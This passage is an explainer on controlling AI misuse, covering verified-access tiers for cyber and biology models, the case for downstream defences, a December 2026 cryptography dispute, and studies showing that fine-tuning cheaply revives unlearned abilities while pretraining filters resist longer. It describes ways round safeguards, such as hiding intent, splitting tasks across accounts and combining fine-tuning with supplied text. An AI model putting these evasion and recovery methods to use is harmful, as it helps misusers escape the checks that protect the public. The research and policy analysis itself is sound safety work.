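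Some uses remain off limits even to approved users. In May, OpenAI said that its safeguards would still block stealing passwords, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Its current rules also forbid approved users from passing their access on to customers and from testing any system without the owner's permission. The rule on permission is hard to enforce because a model usually has a site's address but no information about who owns the site or what the owner has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, what they are targeting and whether they have authorisation; an identity check establishes only who the user is.

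### One model with two levels of safeguards

While OpenAI trains separate cyber models, Anthropic has kept the arrangement it used for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, most recently with *Claude Mythos 5.2* and its public counterpart. With version 5.1, Anthropic began letting ordinary Fable users look for software vulnerabilities but still sent requests for exploits and penetration tests to its weaker Opus models. Approved users can do that work with Mythos. Under this arrangement, Anthropic doesn't have to train a second model, but anyone who gets round Fable's safeguards gains access to the abilities of Mythos.

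According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that secure critical software, started in April with about 50 partners, and Anthropic later announced about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted professionals fewer restrictions on the Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a new version with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

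The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real. Individuals with a paid plan can apply by completing the identity check, describing their security work and accepting the terms. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In six months, a class of model that Anthropic had reserved for about 50 partners became available to independent researchers.

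Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and it allows each organisation up to 75 users. An in-house team must prove that its organisation has a security programme, for example with a current security certificate, and provide evidence of its own experience. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access allows up to 25 users and covers tests on systems such as power grids and the networks banks use to transfer money. Anthropic reviews every application for this tier with the US government, and the applicant must explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

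Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, and any request with stated malicious intent. An attacker who gained approval could evade the last prohibition by not stating their intent.

Access for biologists has expanded more slowly than access for cybersecurity professionals. In August, Anthropic was still limiting biologists and chemists to its Opus models, although it had enrolled the first participants in a scheme for Mythos that became the Life Sciences Verification Program. The program gives professionals Mythos with safeguards adjusted for research and development. Anthropic runs it in partnership with the US government, and in September it planned to open the program to more scientists. Approval under the cyber programme does not remove the biology safeguards. The slower pace makes sense if a few dangerous answers about biology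 could do far more harm than those used in most cybercrime.

### Objections to identity checks

To judge users by their behaviour, a provider has to monitor them. A security team's logs may describe the weakest points in its employer's systems, so a leak could be very useful to an attacker. Customers may also worry that the government will see their logs. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that Anthropic's 30-day retention period lines up with a White House order on voluntarily sharing new models with the government before release. It calls safety monitoring and potential government visibility "adjacent concepts". The worry is understandable because the government also helps to decide who gets the highest tier, although sharing a model is very different from sharing customers' logs.

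Anthropic originally excluded organisations with zero data retention from its cyber programme, according to the application form in its *Cyber Use Case*. It now makes exceptions for some of them and is introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the customer keeps the logs in its own cloud storage, where automated monitoring still runs, and the customer's staff do any human review by default. This protects business secrets better than giving Anthropic the logs, but it is weaker against misuse by the customer, since a dishonest company would be investigating its own requests.

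Another objection is that identity checks exclude researchers who work alone, in small firms or outside the US. An individual, however skilled, cannot normally apply for Daybreak Red or for Anthropic's upper two tiers. A small testing firm without an accreditation or similar proof can still apply for Red Team Access, but it needs at least a year of business registration, two certified testers and recent evidence of work for clients. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, only US organisations could use it, though the company was working with the government to change this. OpenAI's scheme for biology, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, is also limited to select institutions that have service agreements with the company.

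Some exclusions have little to do with what the applicant has done. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real routes to misuse, but an honest security team can do little about the legal risks in its country.

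OpenAI says that it is not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wants to rely on objective criteria and automated checks. But a private company still sets the criteria, and an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity is hard to judge objectively. The best reply is that a uniform restriction would also exclude everyone whom the criteria exclude. The process is also fairly easy for some applicants. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes hitting one of Anthropic's cyber blocks and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after applying.

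Criminals can avoid the identity check by stealing the account of someone who has passed it, which is why OpenAI requires a hardware key. The key keeps the login secret on a physical device, so a thief cannot easily capture it with a fake login page or copy it to another computer. OpenAI announced that individual members would need a key from September 1, and its current rules gave existing users until October 1. Biometric Update reports that members without a key can keep using ChatGPT but lose their special access.

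Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model without a person logging in. Anyone who copies a key can use it, so keys in the lowest tier now expire within seven days, and Anthropic will stop allowing them in that tier on December 15. The upper tiers already require customers to turn keys off. These measures don't help if malicious software is running on a computer where an approved user has already logged in. The provider would then have to notice unusual activity on the account.

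Insiders are harder to stop because they are who they claim to be. For its upper two tiers, Anthropic requires background checks, devices that the organisation controls and restrictions on outgoing network traffic. The organisation can give access only to members of the team named in its application. These rules reduce the number of people who could misuse the model and make it harder to use from home. But organisations themselves attest that the security controls are in place, and a background check cannot show whether an employee will later decide to misuse the model.

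The customer can limit the damage by restricting which systems the model can reach. Goller, who is mainly concerned with AI agents getting out of control, argues that these restrictions matter more than the model's guardrails and belong in the customer's infrastructure. The restrictions would also help against a careless or dishonest employee, but they are of little use when the attackers run the infrastructure.

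The companies' published rules and announcements give no totals for applications, approvals or cases of abuse, so readers cannot tell from them how often approved users misuse their access. OpenAI's "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams were its target in April, and the figures for Project Glasswing count partners, not applicants. The only hint about applications is Anthropic's remark that high demand is delaying its Red Team reviews. Even a published count of abuse would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that the vetting works or that the monitoring misses many cases.

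## The case for wide access and stronger defences

Restrictions and identity checks rely on the company that runs the model to enforce them. Supporters of wide access expect these measures to stop working once someone else offers an equally capable model without them. They would put more effort into protecting the people and systems that misusers attack, since a well-defended hospital is safer whichever model the attacker uses.

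### Why a fixed limit gets harder to hold

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner accepts most of the case for restriction. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that a single attack could be catastrophic. But she doesn't think governments can keep such AI out of circulation indefinitely.

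Her reason is that matching any given level of ability gets cheaper soon after someone first reaches it, even though training the best model keeps getting more expensive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, according to another estimate the paper cites, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used.

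If costs kept falling at that rate, a capability that first cost $100 million would cost $10 million after two years and $100,000 after six. A government that began by supervising a few large companies would end up supervising small businesses and university departments.

Toner distinguishes between two policy targets. A frontier target is the most advanced AI at any given time, whatever it can do, while a fixed-capability target is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice engineer smallpox. Export controls on chips can work for a frontier target because training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, but they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, since a model that can hack the power grid remains dangerous after a better one comes out.

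Hendrycks and colleagues compare dangerous AI to enriched uranium, but Toner thinks the comparison weakens their argument. She imagines that building a bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by monitoring enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Over time, they would intrude on more people and still miss more bombs.

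Most terrorists would not train a model themselves. They could wait for a capable developer to publish its weights, so the number of capable developers matters a great deal. Suppose each has a 5% chance of publishing in a given year. The chance that at least one publishes is about 23% with five developers and about 92% with 50. An international ban on publication could reduce the 5%, but it would have to cover every new developer as training costs fell.

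### Using the time before a capability spreads

The adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in the best models and its wide availability. During the buffer, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests that governments could use the time to help infrastructure operators improve their security and to plan for recovery from a major cyberattack. Software companies could build the newest AI into their defensive products before attackers have anything similar. For biology, she suggests screening DNA orders, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these only as illustrations, since she is not an expert in either field.

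Toner supports some limited delay to lengthen the buffer. She thinks it is valuable that companies keep their newest models private and that comparable open-weight models appear only months or years later. Better forecasting, for example through uplift trials, also lengthens the buffer because defenders can start sooner.

Toner suspects that many supporters of non-proliferation also want only a limited delay but explain this badly. She thinks Hendrycks and colleagues want an indefinite limit, although they also describe non-proliferation as temporary.

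Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave defenders almost no time. Infrastructure operators might also find it extremely hard to change how they work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she writes that she would not "particularly like our chances". She claims only that preparing for a capability to spread is a better use of effort than trying to prevent it from spreading.

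### What the model does not know

Toner's argument is about time. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to restrictions for a different reason, which would apply even if nobody could copy the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to tell whether an output is harmful.

In phishing, for example, the malicious content is on the web page that the email links to, and the fraudster never has to show that page to the model. Disinformation can work in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research that found true but misleading content on social media did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false content. A propagandist could therefore use even a model that never wrote anything false, by asking it for an accurate summary of a news story and adding the misleading context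 himself.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences belong downstream, where attackers use a model's output. An email scanner can check whether a link leads to a known scam, and a DNA manufacturer can check the sequences customers order. They add in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that downstream defences in biology help whether or not the attacker used AI.

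Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally gave the same reason for refusing to make sexual images of adults without their consent, but corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that the model cannot tell who has consented. They still think a developer can reasonably refuse all nude images, because people lose much less than if a model refused to write emails.

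This correction weakens the general argument. Restricting a model can be sensible even when it lacks the relevant context, if legitimate users lose little. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, similarly argues that some measures belong in the model and others outside it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. AI agents also have more context than the chatbots of 2024 did. If a fraudster asks an agent to choose the victims, write the emails and build the fake login page, the purpose is fairly obvious, though a careful fraudster would divide the work among several accounts or models.

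Narayanan and Kapoor would still have experts try to misuse new models, but mainly to warn defenders about coming threats. They want outsiders to run these tests because developers have a reason not to test thoroughly. If a developer found that its model could carry out a whole cyberattack, and it had no way to prevent this, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

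Bernardi and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for downstream defences. Markus Anderljung, their senior author, also helped to make the case for restrictions, and they see the two approaches as complementary. They distinguish "capability-modifying" measures, which affect what AI can do and who can use it, from "adaptation", which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Climate policy has a similar distinction between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer climate.

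Adaptation can happen at three stages. *Avoidance* makes an attack harder to attempt or less attractive, *defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage afterwards. The table gives some examples.

| | Phishing to steal an arms manufacturer's secrets | Cyberattack on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make it harder to find staff contact details | Cooperate with other countries to prosecute attackers |
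| Defence | Flag suspicious emails and limit who can open secret files | Use AI to find and fix flaws |
| Remedy | Keep false documents among the real ones to mislead whoever buys them | Give hospitals backup power and rehearse restarting the grid |

Several mediocre measures can together prevent most of the harm from misuse. Suppose that avoidance deters half of the attackers, defences stop 80% of the remaining attempts, and remedies halve the damage from the attacks that succeed. Only 5% of the original harm would remain. Narayanan and Kapoor call non-proliferation "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made capable models very cheap to train, that protection could disappear quickly, and the damage would be greater if no other defences were ready.

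The calculation is too optimistic for the places that most need help, because their weaknesses tend to occur together. A hospital that cannot afford to update its software may not have good backups either.

### When both sides have the same tool

How well defence can work depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, which is called the offence-defence balance. Narayanan and Kapoor made this balance central to their view of misuse in *AI as Normal Technology*. Software is the clearest example, because a program that finds flaws works equally well for an attacker and for the company that wants to fix them.

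Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds unusual inputs into other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. They nevertheless became mainly defensive tools, because software makers could run them too and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that for a while in the internet's earlier years, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

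The precedent is less reassuring about what happens after someone finds a flaw. A fuzzer typically leaves a person to work out how to exploit it, whereas the best AI models can write the attack as well. A defender who finds the flaw also gains nothing until someone has written a fix and the people at risk have installed it. The number of days for which a system is exposed is roughly:

**Exposure** = days to write and install the fix − days to build the attack − defenders' head start

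Suppose a browser company writes a fix in seven days and its users' computers install it automatically within three more, so the fix is in place within 10 days. The maker of a hospital device also writes a fix in seven days, but the hospital needs another 180 to install it without interrupting treatment, for a total of 187 days. These figures are invented.

| | Days the browser is exposed | Days the hospital device is exposed |
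|---|---|---|
| An attack takes 14 days to build | 0 | 173 |
| AI cuts this to one day | 9 | 186 |
| AI cuts this to one day, but defenders get the AI 30 days earlier | 0 | 156 |

The same head start fully protects the browser but does little for the hospital, which would need about six months. Money for the hospital's computer staff might therefore do more good than another month of restricted access. Narayanan and Kapoor are especially worried about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They consider schemes such as Project Glasswing important but not enough to protect these organisations.

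### The December 2026 cryptography dispute

Encryption may take even longer to repair than hospital software. Banks and websites protect data with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the leading AI companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

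The remedy is to replace the vulnerable methods with "post-quantum" cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, called for this work to speed up immediately. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own deadline forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They also restricted access to their findings, withheld their methods and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

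This is very close to what Toner recommends, since the companies are using secrecy to gain time and defenders are using that time. But secrecy makes it harder for everyone else to know how urgently to act. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the head of the internet company Cloudflare as saying that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common cryptographic methods, could be at risk. On the day of the NSA's warning, government agencies also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was.

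Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but not slower research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust an encryption method only if experts have tried hard to break it. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause in research could leave defenders unaware of a weakness that a foreign government has already found. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but that interest has little bearing on whether discoveries can be contained.

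Goldwasser's position is compatible with withholding the findings for a while but not with stopping the research, and the companies appear to have done both. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed people who say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency is also considering requiring security clearances for sensitive work and an early look at important results. The reported pause is at odds with the joint statement, which approvingly cites Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries.

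The best argument for a pause is that spies can't steal an attack that a company hasn't developed. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal a finished one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the government is right to make such decisions. But Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects foreign companies to do the research anyway. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters.

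One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause has used up almost two-thirds of the American lead. Banks can still replace their encryption in the meantime, but they may learn too late that something else needs replacing too.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already cited the history of encryption controls as a warning. In the 1990s, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption because criminals might use it, but courts and later officials undid most of the controls, and encryption became essential to online shopping and banking. Those controls restricted a defensive tool, whereas the NSA now wants to restrict work on attacks. The episode is therefore good evidence that governments struggle to contain mathematics, but weaker evidence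 that containing it would do harm in this case.

### Harms that defenders cannot repair in time

Supporters of restriction reply that some harms have no adequate downstream defence. New encryption cannot protect messages that a spy agency has already intercepted and stored, and a vaccine cannot help people who die before it is ready. In such cases protection depends almost entirely on preventing the attack, so someone who doubts that DNA screening will catch every dangerous order has good reason to want the model restricted as well.

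They also point out that defenders adapt slowly. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. AI may create problems much faster, and some of the damage may be permanent. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. By December 2026, the American policy on DNA screening had still not taken full effect.

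Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept this criticism of governments. Better defences require legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the American record so far underwhelming. They would still rather improve it than rely on non-proliferation, which they think can gain only a few months. To gain more time, a government might have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit who can use the models that companies host. But a fair comparison of the two approaches has to use the defences that governments are likely to fund and build.

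In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", and that AI developers should bear some of it because they profit from the technology. They knew of no legal tool that would make developers pay. Without one, schools and hospitals have to pay for much of their own protection, while restrictions put more of the cost on developers and their customers.

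## Does a restriction remove the ability?

Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions to fail once someone else builds an equally capable model. A restriction can fail much sooner if the model still has the ability and a user can recover it. Developers usually check a restriction by asking the model dangerous questions. A model that does not know the answers can get the same score as one that knows them but has learned not to give them, yet the two models behave very differently when someone tampers with them.

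### Why suppressed abilities come back

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives this as a reason to expect that changing the pretraining data will change what a model knows. Developers add refusals and apply unlearning later, in a much shorter phase called fine-tuning, which adjusts how the model responds. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it further.

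Fine-tuning rarely removes abilities that a model learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research which found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around an ability, and that a little more fine-tuning can revive the ability. Reviving it is quick because the model does not have to relearn the subject.

RMU, a common unlearning method, scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on the unwanted subject and is meant to leave its other activity unchanged. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used it to suppress medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. At first, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than models that had seen very little of it. But its errors fell steeply almost as soon as Rathi and Radford began training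 it on medical articles. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is one update to the weights after the model has processed a small batch of text.

A model that never saw the subject has nothing to revive, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

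### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much harder that makes the attack. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

The filter had two stages. The first looked for terms from a list drawn from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. In the second stage, a small classifier screened the remaining documents to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology. The strong version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, 8.42% of pretraining documents. The weaker version used the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens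 of training, where the classifier reduced the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They did no better than chance on one of the two tests of knowledge related to biological threats. The team also tried circuit breaking, which here meant training a finished model to scramble its own processing of harmful topics. This worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions, so someone who only asked the models questions would have had little reason to prefer filtering.

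The difference appeared when the team tampered with the models. They first fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, as a company might do with its own harmless documents. This quickly undid the circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. General encyclopedia text could hardly have taught a model specialised facts about pathogens, so the model with circuit breaking must have had that knowledge all along.

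The team then fine-tuned the models on papers related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as methods applied after pretraining did.

This is still not much in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost ability and estimate that the computing would cost about $50.

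That price applies only if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing collection that, together with related tests, had cost its creators over $200,000. They think an attacker without one might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, and that truly dangerous material could be even harder to assemble. So the difficulty of getting the data may protect a filtered model more than the cost of computing does, but nobody knows how good the data would have to be.

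Filtering also did not stop the models from using knowledge that someone supplied. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods partly compensate for each other's weaknesses. But no defence that the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

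This weakness matters more now that AI agents routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if an agent can find the information, a person can find it with the same search tool, so the agent adds little. This is convincing for a fact on a single web page, but less so for knowledge scattered over dozens of technical papers, which a novice might not be able to find or combine.

The provider of a hosted model could use the same weakness by training the model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a library of that material only when a vetted user logs in.

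The team also tried to teach the models false biology by having another AI system rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then adding these versions to the training data. This worked no better than filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. The team suspects that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess well.

### What a proxy benchmark measures

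None of these tests involved asking a model to help make a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of expert-written multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological threats. One question asks which virus-based tool is good at carrying genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. Researchers call this a proxy benchmark because it measures something safer that they hope is related to the ability they are worried about.

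If filtering reduces a model's score to chance, that is good evidence that the filter removed this kind of factual knowledge. It is much weaker evidence that the model can't help someone make a weapon, because making one also requires planning, laboratory skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed. For the same reason, a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. The models in this experiment were weak, since the team stopped training when the unfiltered one could answer half of the standard questions. They would probably have been of little use to a weapon maker even without a filter.

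Multiple-choice tests can also give a misleading measure of what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer in WMDP-Bio gave a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore made two stricter versions. In the first, they removed the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, which had 1,076 questions, they hid the list of options and measured the probability the model assigned to each answer.

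When the team interfered directly with the models' internal activity, the filtered models did surprisingly well on the multiple-choice version of the test but not on the version without answer options. The team suspects that the interference had taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests. If so, a developer who used only the multiple-choice version would have wrongly concluded that the filter had failed.

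### The effect of model size

Later studies of language models used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did, but they trained the same design at several sizes, which can reveal a trend across sizes. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to keep them from learning medicine. They compared removing whole documents with removing individual tokens. A token filter can, for example, remove one sentence about disease from a news article about farming and keep the rest.

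Both methods worked better in larger models. With document filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/30 of the computing power. With token filtering, it did only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams, but its scores in subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall.

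Rathi and Radford also measured how much fine-tuning on medical text the largest models needed to match an unfiltered one. The token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as the unlearned model, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering. The two experiments differed in subject, model size and measure of success, so neither ratio reliably predicts how a filter would perform in another model.

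In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make filtered models even more resistant to relearning what was filtered out. Filters miss some relevant text, so they added a second measure during pretraining. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. They counted how many tokens of medical articles each model had to train on to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size.

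| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 170,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 170,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 160,000 tokens | 1,580,000 tokens |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 150,000 tokens | 2,090,000 tokens |

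Unlearning after pretraining added little resistance at any model size. Suppression during pretraining tripled the resistance of the smallest model and increased that of the largest about twentyfold, to 2.09 million tokens. That is still only about as much text as 20 novels, compared with about one novel for filtering alone.

These totals are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, probably in part because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical articles. A model can improve at this by learning the style of medical journals before it learns much medicine. The ratios between the methods are therefore more informative than the totals.

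Every method in the table also made the models worse at biology questions, although Glarou and Jaggi were trying to remove only medical knowledge. When a study reports no loss of "unrelated" ability, a biologist should check which subjects its authors counted as unrelated.

It is unclear whether the trend continues in the largest commercial models. Several leading developers say they filter pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

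### Models of DNA and proteins

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually release the weights of these models, and leaving data about dangerous viruses out of training has become the standard safeguard. Evo 2, for example, learned from about 9 trillion letters of DNA, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion made the model worse at tasks involving human viruses.

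Two teams tested in 2025 whether fine-tuning could reverse the exclusion. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. The model became slightly better at predicting the genomes of 12 other human viruses, but its performance was not statistically significantly different from that of a control model fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria.

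In a second test, the models had to predict which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade immunity. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance (a score of 0.5), the fine-tuned version scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8. Fine-tuning had restored some ability, but someone intending misuse would still have done better with the specialised tool.

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that recovery depended on how closely the viruses were related. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on some species quickly improved its performance on others in the same genus, the next grouping above species, but improved it much less, or not at all, on viruses from a different genus. A filter that excludes only a few notorious viruses may therefore do little if their close relatives remain available.

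Neither team could compare Evo 2 with an otherwise identical model that had been trained on the missing viruses. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, avoided this problem by training protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering out the viral data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins.

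The filter's effect again grew with model size. Larger models normally predict better how a mutation will affect a protein. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out viral proteins, larger size brought only 36% of the usual improvement for viral proteins but 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss came from one viral family, the retroviruses, so an average over all viruses can make a filter's effect look broader than it is.

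Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. Larger models needed more computing, but retraining even the largest cost less than $80. Most of the data is already public, so someone retraining a protein model does not have to pay experts to assemble it, unlike the attacker in *Deep Ignorance*. The skill required may also be falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists help with removing these safeguards as one way language models could increase biological risk. It concludes that filtering slows down or deters adversaries rather than blocking them.

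Maiwald and colleagues see more promise in controlling the data. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models mostly lost ability on those families and did not make up for it by learning from the other families. If a laboratory discovered a new family of viruses and kept the sequences private, a model trained on public data would probably remain bad at predicting them. Withholding new sequences doesn't help with the many that anyone can already download.

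These experiments have the same limitation as WMDP-Bio. Predicting viral proteins is a useful scientific skill, and no test yet shows how much improving it would help someone who wanted to cause harm.

### Toxic text, explicit images and hacking

Filtering out toxic text has worked less well. Maini et al. and Li et al., both discussed by O'Brien et al., trained models on text without insults, threats and similar material. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on unfiltered text. Both teams suggested that a model may need to recognise harmful behaviour to avoid it.

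O'Brien and colleagues examined models from Maini's team and found that filtering did not consistently help them resist fine-tuning either. They suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small share of documents. Rudeness and a willingness to help with crimes are tendencies that a model can pick up without learning any particular fact; for example, a model that has never seen an insult has still learned the ordinary words used in one.

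This is only a hypothesis, but an experiment by Rathi and Radford supports it. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model that had learned from token-filtered text then refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. Rathi and Radford think this is because the model only had to detect unfamiliar words. That would not work for insults, which consist mostly of familiar words.

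The method of filtering also mattered. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Filtered models were also poor at distinguishing branches of medicine, so a developer could not easily train them to discuss neurology but refuse questions about infectious disease.

Explicit images are hard to filter out of training data without also losing harmless ones, because the two have so much in common. Stability AI filtered sexual content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, then found that the filter had also removed many ordinary pictures of people. It loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later. The weights were public, so users could also fine-tune the model on explicit images.

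Hacking is probably more like explicit images than virology. A model can learn to find flaws by reading ordinary code and bug reports, and a developer who removed those from the training data would get a poor programming assistant. The evidence that filtering works comes mostly from biology and medicine, so we can infer little from it about whether filtering could produce a model that writes good software but cannot attack it.

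### Putting the dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes the ability away from legitimate users. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training two leading models is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, GRAM, which confines dual-use knowledge to removable parts of a single model.

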